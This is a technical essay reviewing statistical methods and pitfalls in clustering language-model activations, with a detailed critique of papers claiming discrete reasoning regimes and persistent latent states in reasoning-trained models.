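Averaging over an answer makes the contribution of these same values depend on the answer's length. If the average includes the first token, that token's largest value adds about 128 to the average in a 20-token text and 13 in a 200-token text, while most other dimensions differ by less than 1. K-means would then group texts by length. The amount of distortion depends on the model. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports that 5% of positions account for 68.4% of the variance across positions in Mistral 7B, compared with 14–16% in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

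Leaving out the first token removes the most obvious cluster, but that token can still influence later tokens. Llama and Mistral prompts begin with the same special marker, whereas Qwen prompts can begin with any word. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) examined parts of Qwen2.5 3B's attention blocks that read from the first token. In two of these parts, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the output's main direction. Qwen's computation may therefore differ throughout a prompt depending on whether it begins with "What" or "The".

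A few dimensions can also dominate distances between ordinary tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied cosine similarity in four older models. Removing one of the 768 dimensions in layer 11 of BERT left similarities that explained under 5% of the variance in the original ones. The dominant dimensions often tracked full stops and the first position.

In the older models GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant dimensions to zero near the end of the network barely changed the predictions. But when Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of the very large values in Llama 2 7B to zero where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. These results don't conflict, because the experiments used different models and layers, but an analyst can't infer from a value's size how much the model depends on it.

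### Language, genre and prompt format

Models also represent what kind of text they are processing. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) averaged Mistral 7B's activations over passages and trained simple classifiers to identify the genre. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 on five mostly distinct genres and 0.71 on eight overlapping genres of web page. This shows that the activations contain information about genre, but, as with the classifiers that identify a person's task from brain connectivity, it doesn't show that k-means would find the same groups.

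Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps between the regions different languages occupy in multilingual models. A mixed-language dataset could therefore produce clean clusters that only separate English from French. Format can matter as much as language. In their own experiment, adding worked examples to the same questions was enough to make the clusters match the subject areas.

### Why these variables are only partly like head motion

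Head motion corrupts a measurement of the brain, but position, word identity and even the very large values are part of the model's actual state, and the model may fail without them. Whether they are a nuisance depends on the research question. Someone studying how a model keeps track of its place in a text would want the position part and might discard the topic.

Drowsiness is a closer parallel than head motion in this respect, because it is a real brain state that can be mistaken for a different one. Activations have no single correct cleaned version, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a regime before deciding what to remove. But word identity, position and text length are known exactly, whereas brain researchers must estimate how far a head moved. A researcher can also put the same sentence at position 10 and position 400 and see what changes.

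### Controls

Matched prompts are the best control where they are possible. If every prompt ends with the same word, at the same position and in the same format, those variables cannot explain the differences between clusters. Matching narrows the dataset, though, and some variables can't be matched. For example, famous and obscure names can be matched on number of tokens but not on how common they are.

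Standardising is simpler. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates merely through its scale:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardising with removing the leading principal components and with converting the values to ranks. Standardising brought similarities between words closest to human judgements. It should come after removing first tokens. In the 500-token example, first tokens would inflate the standard deviation of the largest dimension to about 114, which would squeeze the ordinary tokens together and still leave the first tokens 22 standard deviations away from them.

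Analysts can also regress out known variables, as brain researchers do with head movement. The simplest version uses Song and Zhong's split and subtracts $\text{pos}_t$ from every activation at position t. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly splits activations into a positional and a semantic vector. As with head motion, a single average correction can leave some of the effect behind. If position affects code and prose differently, the corrected activations will still contain information about position.

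Clustering within strata avoids assuming one average effect. For example, the analyst clusters only the occurrences of "in" between positions 50 and 100 of English news stories, then repeats this for other words and positions and checks whether the same split recurs. Each stratum has less data, but more data is easy to collect from a language model. Subject matter may still determine the clusters, as it did when Qwen's "in" tokens formed a medical cluster.

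Another check is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights, which has the same architecture and input but has learned nothing. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used such a model as a control, and their classifiers did better on the trained model. The post *transformers resist their own architecture* ran HDBSCAN on GPT-2 Large with trained and with random weights. Both versions had clusters containing roughly similar shares of tokens, but the trained model had more and smaller clusters. Dense clusters are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned separate ways of computing.

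The cheapest check is to predict the cluster labels from surface variables alone. The analyst trains a classifier on length, position, the current word, its frequency, language and format, without the activations, and tests it on new texts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, two clusters and only one surface variable, length:

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 450 answers, 90% correct | 50 answers, 90% correct |
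| Long answers | 150 answers, 50% correct | 350 answers, 50% correct |
| All answers | 600 answers, 80% correct | 400 answers, 55% correct |

Predicting A for short answers and B for long ones gives the right cluster 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting A. Among answers of similar length, the two clusters are equally accurate, so knowing the cluster doesn't help predict correctness once length is known. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row might miss this and call A "recall" and B "guessing".

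If the short answers were instead 94% correct in A and 54% correct in B, length would predict the clusters just as well, but the clusters would also carry information about correctness that length does not. The analyst therefore needs both steps, since a high score on the first is not enough to dismiss a cluster.

### When a control removes the regime

A surface variable may predict the clusters because the regime produces that variable. If a model hedges when it guesses, its guesses will be longer than its recalled answers, and removing the effect of length will also remove much of the difference between guessing and recall.

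The size of the loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose half the answers are guesses, and that one direction in the activations has an average of +a for guesses and −a for recalled answers. Length has no effect of its own, but its correlation with guessing is ρ. Regressing out length shrinks the gap between the two averages:

$$2a\;\longrightarrow\;2a\,(1-\rho^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the gap remains, and k-means may well miss it. An analyst would then conclude that the clusters were "just length", although in this example the regime was real and length was its by-product. Subtracting each text's average activation to remove its topic carries a similar risk, because if the model guesses throughout a text, the guessing is part of that average and is removed too.

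Statistics alone cannot settle which came first, but with a language model the analyst can separate the two. One way is to require one-word answers, though that instruction might change how the model works. Another is to cluster the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of the answer and so before the answer's length can have affected them. The model may, however, already represent how long its answer will be.

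## Four reasoning regimes in eight language models

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) looked for regimes in how a model's state changes from one sentence of its reasoning to the next. They concluded that eight open models share four regimes, and suggested that some may be misaligned. They clustered prediction errors instead of activations, which should weaken the topic clusters described in the previous section.

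### From sentences to prediction errors

The eight models ranged from Gemma 2B to Llama 2 70B. They wrote out their reasoning on questions about arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge. The researchers recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence, rather than at each token, because the change from one token to the next is small and mostly reflects syntax. This produced about 9,800 traces with 40,000 steps between sentences. The average trace therefore has only about four steps, which is very few for observing whether a regime persists or changes to another.

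After discarding steps in which the state barely moved, they fitted one linear rule to all the rest:

$$h_{t+1} \approx A\,h_t + c$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at the end of sentence t, and the matrix A and vector c are the same for every step. The rule accounted for about half the variance in the next state (R² ≈ 0.51). Some of that fit probably comes from whatever stays constant through an answer, such as its subject.

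The error is the part of the next state that the rule misses:

$$\xi_t = h_{t+1} - A\,h_t - c$$

Subtracting the prediction removes much of what carries over from the previous sentence. If one linear rule with bell-shaped noise governed every step, the errors would form a single bell-shaped cloud. If the model sometimes followed a second rule, perhaps one that pushed the model's state towards a conclusion, the errors from those steps would gather elsewhere.

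Carson and Reisizadeh reduced the errors to 40 principal components and fitted a Gaussian mixture. They report that the components hold about half the variance, but a value in their appendix would put the share at three quarters. The appendix gives the relative size of the discarded part as 0.50. That measure is the square root of the discarded share of the variance, so discarding half the variance would give 0.71.

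BIC and a related score, AIC, indicated four regimes (K = 4). The paper doesn't report the scores or any results for K = 3 or K = 5. It describes four regimes as an efficient approximation to a more complex pattern. The researchers then fitted a switching model with four regimes, each with its own linear rule. On held-out traces, the model's R² was about 0.68. The next section explains such models and how to estimate them.

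### One cloud, several Gaussians

A Gaussian mixture can need several components to describe a single group. Suppose that every error comes from one cloud with one centre, but that some steps are larger than others, perhaps because some sentences are longer:

$$\zeta = s \cdot g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

ζ is the error after the reduction to 40 dimensions, and the size s varies smoothly from step to step. The result has heavier tails than a bell curve, meaning more very large errors and more very small ones. Nothing switches. But two Gaussians with the same centre, one narrow and one wide, will fit the data better than one Gaussian, and a third of intermediate width may improve the fit again.

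BIC's penalty does little to prevent this. In 40 dimensions, an extra component adds 861 parameters: 40 for its centre, 820 for its shape and one for its share of the data. With 40,000 steps, BIC accepts the component if it raises the log-likelihood by

$$\frac{861 \times \ln 40{,}000}{2} \approx 4{,}560$$

or about 0.11 per step, which amounts to making a typical step 12% more probable. Compare that with the misfit from mildly heavy tails. A t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks almost the same as a bell curve in one dimension. In 40 dimensions, the true t-distribution makes a typical point about 4.8 times as probable as the best single Gaussian does. Two concentric Gaussians recover most of that difference, so BIC will choose more than one component for data that has one centre and no regimes.

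Statisticians have seen the same failure in simulations. Hennig and Coretto (2020), in *An adequacy approach for deciding the number of clusters*, generated three heavy-tailed clusters that were clearly visible in a plot, and BIC chose six Gaussians. It still chose six when they added a component to absorb outliers. In the simulations of *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (2021), the data did come from a Gaussian mixture, but forcing all components to have the same spread made BIC overestimate their number by two to eight with 1,000 points.

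The chosen K also tends to grow with sample size, as Cai and colleagues found with gene-expression data. An analysis of 400,000 steps might have found six or seven regimes instead of the four found in 40,000.

Carson and Reisizadeh do have evidence beyond BIC. The four components have visibly different centres on a plot of the first two dimensions, and the histograms of error size have several humps. The different centres are weak evidence, since a mixture will also place its components side by side along a lopsided or curved cloud. The humps are stronger evidence, because the smooth heavy-tailed cloud described above would not produce them. They argue that the humps rule out a single source of noise, and show in support that Gaussian and Laplace distributions both fit the error sizes badly. Those two failed fits do not exclude every other single-humped distribution, but several clear humps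 would.

Humps in a histogram of *size* mean that the data contain groups of steps with different typical errors. The groups could correspond to regimes or to the eight models.

### Eight models in one dataset

An activation has 2,048 numbers in Gemma 2B and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B, so the same matrix A or set of principal components cannot apply to both. The paper describes a single linear rule and a single corpus but does not explain how it combined models of different widths.

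If the researchers scaled every dimension to a variance of 1, as they did in a later experiment, the length of an error would depend on the model's width. With R² at 0.51, each dimension has an error variance of about 0.49, so a typical error has length

$$\lVert \xi \rVert \approx \sqrt{0.49\,D}$$

where D is the width. That is about 32 for Gemma 2B and 63 for Llama 2 70B. The eight models have five different widths, so pooling them could produce up to five humps even if every model reasoned in exactly one way. Keeping 40 components would not remove the effect if those components held the same share of the variance in each model, because the errors would shrink in proportion. Without any scaling, the models would still differ, since activations in some are many times larger than in others.

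Pooling the eight models could also explain the better prediction. If a mixture component picked out one family of models, the switching model could apply that family's own rule, which would predict better than one rule shared by all eight. Counting how often each model's steps fall in each regime would be an easy check. If the regimes only separated models or families, no trace would move from one regime to another, but the paper does not report how often traces move between the four regimes.

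The filter on small steps adds another complication. The researchers removed steps of length 10 or less "in normalized units", which they do not define. In one dimension, cutting the middle out of a bell curve leaves two separate lumps, and a mixture model will fit two components to them. In thousands of dimensions, the cut may remove almost nothing, or it may remove many steps from the narrow models and few from the wide ones, depending on the units. A model stuck in a loop, repeating nearly the same sentence, would also produce very small steps, so the filter would tend to remove them, even though the paper calls one of its regimes "failure loops".

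The choice of layer matters too. The final layer predicts the next token, so its state at the end of a sentence depends heavily on how the next sentence will begin. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, favour middle layers because final-layer states tend to collapse into a few modes of token prediction. Errors could therefore group by whether the next token is "So", "The", a digit or the end of the answer. Such groups would appear even within a single model, so pooling would not explain them, but they would reflect the next token more than a way of reasoning.

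### What switching adds to prediction

The researchers removed parts of the switching model one at a time and tested what was left on held-out data.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with only a fixed push | 0.35 |

The full model scores 0.74 here but 0.68 elsewhere in the paper, which does not explain the difference. Switching between regimes adds 0.16 over the one-regime model in the same 40 components, which is the fairest comparison. The score drops most in the last row, where each regime pushes the state in a fixed direction regardless of where it is, so knowing the current state raises the score more than knowing the regime. The model with four regimes in all dimensions probably scores low because it overfits. Even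 at a width of 2,048, its four matrices would contain 17 million numbers, estimated from 40,000 steps.

A gain of 0.16 would be good evidence that one linear rule is not enough, provided that the regime probabilities do not depend on $h_{t+1}$, the state being predicted. The paper is inconsistent on this. Its main text defines the probabilities using only the states up to $h_t$, but the formula in its appendix uses the whole trace, including $h_{t+1}$.

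This kind of hindsight can produce a high R² from noise. Going from 0.51 to 0.68 means explaining 35% of the remaining variance. If the errors formed one unpredictable bell-shaped cloud, an analyst could cut it in half along each of its two widest axes. By looking at each error before naming its quarter, the analyst could "predict" 64% of the variance on those axes, as with the split bell curve in the first section. If the two axes carried 55% of the errors' total variance, the apparent gain would be the full 35%. The researchers could test for this with surrogate data, by simulating traces from one linear rule with errors drawn at random from the real ones and checking whether the switching model still seemed to predict better.

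Carson and Reisizadeh also tested how well a switching model fitted to one language model on one task transfers to other tasks and models. R² was 0.69 to 0.74 on the same model and task, 0.60 to 0.66 on a new task with the same model, and 0.28 to 0.55 on a different model. The highest score on a different model came from moving between two sizes of Gemma. Carson and Reisizadeh take these results as a sign that the method captures some structure common to all the models, as well as much that is specific to each.

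The scores on the same model and task are too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the regressions on the same traces. If the 40,000 steps were spread evenly over models and tasks, each model-task pair would have about 600 to 700 steps, or perhaps 170 per regime. A regression with 40 predictors and 170 data points explains about a quarter of the variance even in pure noise. Some of the drop in scores on new tasks may therefore be due to overfitting.

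The scores on other models are hard to interpret for a different reason. The 40 components of Llama 2 70B do not exist in Mistral 7B, so the researchers presumably matched the two models' components in order, first to first, even though the matched components have no shared meaning. A rule can still transfer if it only shrinks the state towards its average. If the states of neighbouring sentences correlate at 0.65, predicting that the next state will be 0.65 times the current one gives an R² of 0.42 in any model, whatever its components represent. The paper mentions that switching often beat a plain linear model in these transfers but does not show the comparison. It also does not test whether the third regime in one model resembles any regime in another.

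### The names and the misaligned state

The paper offers no evidence for names such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploratory variance and failure loops, or for its suggestion that some of the four regimes are misaligned. It prints no sentences from any regime, reports no accuracy by regime, and describes no attempt to have people or a language model label the sentences without seeing the clusters. The researchers measured the shape of the errors and the gain in prediction, and interpreted these as signs of reasoning phases.

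The support for misaligned states comes from a separate experiment with its own data and its own regimes. The researchers gave Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B questions on twelve themes of misinformation, such as vaccines and conspiracy theories. Some traces had neutral prompts and others had misleading prompts inserted at fixed points. Each ran for about 50 sentences. After every sentence, the researchers asked the model whether the false claim was true, and computed a belief score:

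$$b = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Scores gathered near 0 and 1, so the researchers fitted three regimes, which they call factual, transitional and misinformation-adherent. The switching model predicted the final belief correctly 88% of the time for Llama and 85% for Gemma. Its R² for the next state was 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. These values are higher than those of the linear baseline and a small recurrent neural network, whether the comparison uses the paper's table or its text, which report different figures for both baselines. The linear baseline's R² is 0.35 and 0.33 in the table but about 0.45 in the text.

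This is the best evidence in the paper, because the belief score gives the regimes a meaning that does not depend on looking at clusters. It also compares switching with a linear rule within each language model, so pooling cannot explain the gain. But two peaks in the score do not imply two states inside the model. The score is an S-shaped function of the difference between two log-probabilities:

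$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \ln P(\text{True}) - \ln P(\text{False})$$

If d follows one broad bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, 73% of the scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, and a histogram of the scores shows two peaks with a dip between them. The researchers also created two groups of traces by misleading the model in some and not in others. A histogram of d for the misled traces alone would be more informative.

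"Misaligned" is also used narrowly here, for a model that starts to accept a false claim after repeated prompting. Such a model has been misled, which matters for safety, but it isn't necessarily deceiving anyone or pursuing its own aims. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the four regimes found in ordinary reasoning is misaligned in this sense.

### Later tests of the same idea

Gupta and Kumar's *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* is the closest thing to a critical test. They fitted switching models to a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, while it solved 997 mathematics problems. The inferred states tracked position in the text and token type, but had almost no relation to labelled phases of reasoning, with normalised mutual information of at most 0.005. The directions that best separated the phases were also unrelated to the principal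 components, so a reduction like the one to 40 components could discard the signal that the names refer to.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process. Their result doesn't quite establish this, because a model might have regimes that don't correspond to the phases people would label. They also used a different model and layer from Carson and Reisizadeh. But they tested whether inferred states match reasoning phases, which Carson and Reisizadeh did not, and found no match.

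Harrasse and colleagues are more favourable to regimes, but they found a smaller benefit from switching. Fitting one language model at a time on two sets of mathematics problems, they found that switching raised R² by between 0.035 and 0.116 over a single linear rule. Their method differs in several ways, so the comparison is rough, though one would expect a smaller gain if pooling had inflated the earlier one. A third study, Abbas's *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, uses a switching model with modes called normal, insight and backtrack. The model is fitted to another model's scores for each reasoning step, so it provides no evidence about regimes in activations.

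Two studies suggest that position within the answer may be another source of the four clusters. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that successive steps of mathematical reasoning occupy different regions of activation space, which become easier to separate in deeper layers. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues found a path that makes exactly one turn over the course of an answer, also more strongly in later layers. A linear rule can rotate a state by a fixed angle, but the path would turn 72 degrees per sentence in a five-sentence answer and 36 in a ten-sentence answer. Using one rule for both would therefore leave errors that depend on the answer's length and the position within it.

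Since the average trace had about four steps, the regimes might correspond roughly to the first step, the second step and so on. Counting how often each regime occurs at each sentence number and in each language model would test both this and the pooling explanation. The researchers released only aggregate statistics and withheld the fitted switching models, citing the risk of misuse, so anyone else would have to collect the activations again.

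## Persistent states in models trained to reason

A reasoning model usually begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to work through problems in writing. In July 2026, Harrasse and colleagues examined how that training changes a model's activations from sentence to sentence. They concluded that it makes a model's states more distinct and, in some models, makes them last longer. They fitted each model separately, which avoids the pooling problem behind the four regimes in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*.

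The study compared four pairs of models. For three pairs, DeepSeek had made the reasoning versions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on solutions from its larger R1 model. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, both from Alibaba. The problems came from the benchmarks GSM8K and SVAMP (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

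### The switching model and how to fit it

The researchers took the activation at the last token of each sentence and compressed it into a shorter list of numbers, $z_t$. They then assumed that a hidden state $s_t$, one of K possibilities, decides how each sentence leads to the next:

$$z_{t+1}=A_k\,z_t+b_k+\text{noise}_k\qquad\text{when } s_t=k$$

Each state has its own matrix A, constant offset b and Gaussian noise, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability that state j follows state i. With only one state (K = 1), this is the linear autoregressive model that neuroscientists use to generate surrogate data. A state is a rule for how activations change, not a region of activation space, so activations can move far without a change of state.

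Nobody observes the states, and the rules are also unknown. If an analyst knew either one, estimating the other would be easy. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets round this by alternating between them:

1. Start with rough guesses at the K rules and the transition probabilities.

2. For each sentence, calculate the probability of each state given the whole trace, $\gamma_t(k)=P(s_t=k\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$. One pass through the trace carries information forwards from earlier sentences, and another carries it backwards from later ones.

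3. Refit each rule by least squares, counting each step in proportion to the probability that the rule governed it. For state k, this means choosing A and b to minimise

$$\sum_t \gamma_t(k)\,\lVert z_{t+1}-A_kz_t-b_k\rVert^2$$

4. Re-estimate the transition probabilities from the expected number of moves between states, and return to step 2.

Harrasse and colleagues ran 50 rounds, assigned each sentence its most probable state, and chose K by BIC. As in the study with four regimes, a sentence's label depends partly on the sentences after it, which can inflate the results of a prediction test.

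### An encoder from neuroscience

The compression used CEBRA, a method that Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, developed for recordings of neurons. CEBRA trains a small neural network, called an encoder, on comparisons. In the version for language models, the encoder receives a sentence's activation, the activation of a neighbouring sentence, and several from distant sentences or other problems. It learns to place the neighbour close and the others far away, by minimising

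$$\mathcal L=-\ln\frac{e^{z\cdot z_+/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_+$ is the neighbour, the $z_j$ are the other sentences, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The lists are scaled to length 1, so each product is a similarity between −1 and 1. If τ is 0.1, the neighbour has a similarity of 0.8, and a single distant sentence has 0.6, the loss is 0.13. Lowering the distant sentence's similarity to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.002.

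Schneider and colleagues tried CEBRA on brain recordings from rats running along a 1.6-metre track. Using only the order of the recordings, it produced a loop that resembled the rat's position on the track. CEBRA had found something the brain represents, but position is a continuous variable rather than a set of discrete states.

Training this encoder to pull neighbouring sentences together makes them tend to share a state, which can inflate measures of persistence. The researchers therefore retrained it with pairs drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences of the same trace, and fixed K at 5. On GSM8K, the chance that the Qwen-14B base model stayed in the same state fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so a good deal of its measured persistence came from the encoder's original training. The reasoning model's figure fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Across the three smaller model pairs and four benchmarks,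 the reasoning model remained more persistent than the base model in all 12 comparisons.

This is good evidence that pairing neighbours did not create the difference between the models. But random pairs from one trace still come from the same problem, so the encoder can learn the problem's subject, and a state that represents a subject such as percentages will also persist. The researchers also tried principal components, which involve no pairing. They report that the difference between base and reasoning models remained, but the states were more numerous and much less persistent.

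If the encoder is fitted before the switching model, the rules of change that EM finds in a CEBRA embedding may also partly be products of the embedding. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) proved that contrastive training without a model of how states evolve cannot in general recover the true rules. In simulations with real switching, an encoder trained this way recovered 77% of the variance in the underlying variables, compared with 99.5% when it was trained together with a switching model.

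### What changed after reasoning training

The main table averages over the four benchmarks. Each cell gives the base model's value, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | Number of states | Persistence | Distance from random switching | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.07 |
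| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.17, 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.11 |

Persistence is the share of steps on which the state stays the same. The spectral gap is small when the sequence is slow to forget which state it started in. The distance from random switching compares each row of the transition table with a row in which all K states are equally likely:

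$$\text{TVD}_i=\tfrac12\sum_j\left|T_{ij}-\tfrac1K\right|$$

This distance rose in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent evidence that reasoning training differentiates the transitions. Most of it follows from the two columns before it. If a model stays in its state with probability p, and otherwise moves to any of the other states with equal probability, the formula reduces to

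$$\text{TVD}=p-\frac1K$$

Putting the table's persistence values and state counts into this expression gives every published distance to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, persistence fell slightly, so the whole rise in distance comes from the larger number of states. The distance depends on almost nothing besides persistence and the number of states. For example, if a model with five states leaves its current state only a fifth of the time, the distance is the same whether it always goes from planning to calculating or moves to another state at random.

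The reported state counts seem to be the values of K that BIC selected. The paper defines the count as an effective number, which would be about 1.9 if a model used three states 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. But the values for single benchmarks are all multiples of a fifth or an eighth, as they would be if whole numbers were averaged over five or eight runs. The claim about differentiated transitions therefore depends heavily on BIC.

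For the three smaller pairs, the table also uses results from the models' final layers, although the researchers prefer middle layers. Averaging the two depths gives similar results, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the main pattern.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may produce persistent states, because rewarding correct final answers favours models that stick to a coherent strategy. Three of the four pairs cannot test this directly because they use DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained to imitate written solutions and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 solutions from R1 and tracked the states during training. The number of states rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500 within the first quarter of training, but persistence fell over the run. They suggest that persistence may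 need longer or fuller training.

### Problems that both models solve

Reasoning models get more answers right, so the states might differ only because correct solutions differ from failed ones. To test this, the researchers kept only the GSM8K problems that both models in a pair solved, and again set K to 5.

| Pair | Problems | Mean segment, base | Mean segment, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,065 | 2.18 sentences | 4.73 sentences |
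| Qwen 14B | 1,116 | 2.86 sentences | 8.65 sentences |

A segment is an unbroken run of sentences in one state. The difference is large, and correctness cannot explain it. The other benchmarks had too few shared successes to fit the model reliably.

Reasoning models might have more persistent states because they usually write much longer solutions. Suppose both models set up a problem, calculate and conclude, with one state for each stage. In a six-sentence solution, two of the five steps change state, so persistence is 0.60 and the mean segment is two sentences. In a 60-sentence solution with the same three stages, persistence is 0.97 and the mean segment is 20 sentences. None of the paper's controls equalises length. Comparing the number of segments per solution would help test this explanation, since a reasoning model that only writes more at each stage would have as many segments as the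 other model.

### Splitting one state into two

Persistence also depends on K, and more data cannot remove this dependence. Harrasse and colleagues prove this with a theorem about clones, which are extra states that follow exactly the same rule as an existing state.

Take a process with two real states, A and B, each lasting to the next step with probability 0.8. Persistence is 0.8. Now fit three states by splitting B into B1 and B2, with the same matrix, push and noise, and let the process pick between the two at random whenever it is in B:

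| From | to A | to B1 | to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The process spends half its time in A and a quarter in each clone, so its persistence is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This model still assigns every sequence of activations the same probability as the original does, because moving from B1 to B2 has no observable effect. If the clones always alternated, persistence would be 0.4. These versions all fit the data equally well, so persistence has no single correct value once K exceeds the true number of states.

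Splitting a state into clones can also distort the distance from random switching, and can even increase it. Suppose the process never switches between clones, so it stays in the one it entered until it returns to A. Persistence is still 0.8, but the distance rises from 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.30 to 0.8 − 1/3 = 0.47. This resembles the Qwen-14B result, where persistence hardly changed while the state count and the distance rose.

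BIC should reject a clone if the data came from a switching linear model, because the clone adds parameters without improving the likelihood. It offers much less protection if the model's assumptions are slightly wrong, as is also true of Gaussian mixtures.

Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, measured how often BIC chooses too many states. They simulated animal movements with two states and 5,000 observations, adding one complication at a time. When the fitted model matched the simulation, BIC chose two states in all 100 runs. With outliers in 0.5% of the data, it chose too many in 70% of runs. It did so in 86% of runs when the chance of switching varied with the time of day, and in 95% when each observation depended on the one before it within a state. When stays in one state had a typical length, which a Markov chain cannot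 represent, it always chose three. Written solutions probably have several of these features at once, since a conclusion, for example, comes at the end and is usually short.

More data can also raise the number of states chosen. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) notes this effect for the number of states that predicts best. If reasoning models write more sentences on the same problems, the extra data can lead BIC to select more states. Fitting both models to equal numbers of sentences would show how much of the rise in K comes from the extra data.

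The choice of K can reverse a comparison. On GSM8K, selecting K by BIC gave an average of 3.6 states for the Qwen-14B base model and 6.6 for its reasoning version, and the base model was more persistent (0.81 against 0.75). With K fixed at 5, the reasoning model was more persistent (0.82 against 0.74). Using the same K for both models does not necessarily make the comparison fair. If BIC's estimates are roughly right, five states are too many for the base model, and by the clone theorem its persistence could be artificially low. The segment lengths of 2.86 and 8.65 also come from a five-state fit, so the same uncertainty applies to them.

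### Shuffled sentences and a linear alternative

In another control, the researchers shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the switching model, which produced shorter segments. For the Qwen-14B reasoning model on GSM8K, the mean length fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. In all 12 comparisons, the reasoning model's lead over the base model was larger when the sentences were in their original order. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the states depend on the order of the reasoning and not just on which activations occur.

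That conclusion is sound, but order matters in any signal that changes gradually. Shuffling destroys autocorrelation, the resemblance between neighbouring sentences, along with any switching. Linear surrogates, by contrast, keep the autocorrelation and remove only the switching. Consider a single number that follows one linear rule with no states:

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+\text{noise}$$

Call it "state 1" when x is positive and "state 2" when x is negative. The label stays the same with probability

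$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin 0.9}{\pi}\approx0.86$$

which gives segments of about seven steps. After shuffling, the average is two. With a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the original segments average 3.4 steps. A reasoning model whose activations merely drifted more slowly than its base model's could therefore have longer segments and lose them when shuffled, without having any states.

Segments can also stay long after shuffling. In the Llama base model on MATH-500, shuffling reduced the mean segment length only from 3.91 to 3.71 sentences. This would happen if one state covered most sentences, or if whole traces stayed in one state because of their subject.

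The paper's comparison with a single linear autoregressive rule is closer to the right test because that rule already allows for gradual drift. The table gives the gain in R² from adding switching.

| Benchmark | Pair | Gain, base | Gain, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 14B | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 1.5B | 0.072 | 0.035 |
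| MATH-500 | Qwen 14B | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 8B | 0.116 | 0.042 |

Switching helps in every case, but it helps the base model more in all six pairs, which makes it harder to claim that reasoning training produces richer switching. At middle layers on GSM8K and SVAMP, the switching model's R² was 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning models and 0.45 to 0.65 for base models. The reasoning models therefore had more variance left to explain, so their smaller gains aren't because they were already easy to predict. The paper doesn't tabulate the gain for SVAMP or MMLU-Pro.

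Outperforming a single linear rule doesn't establish separate states either, because switching linear models can also approximate smooth curved dynamics, much as short straight lines approximate a curve. González Laiz and colleagues use them this way, with 100 to 200 matrices on datasets of a million points, and those matrices wouldn't count as separate regimes. Distinguishing separate states from smooth dynamics would require comparing the switching model with a smooth nonlinear one.

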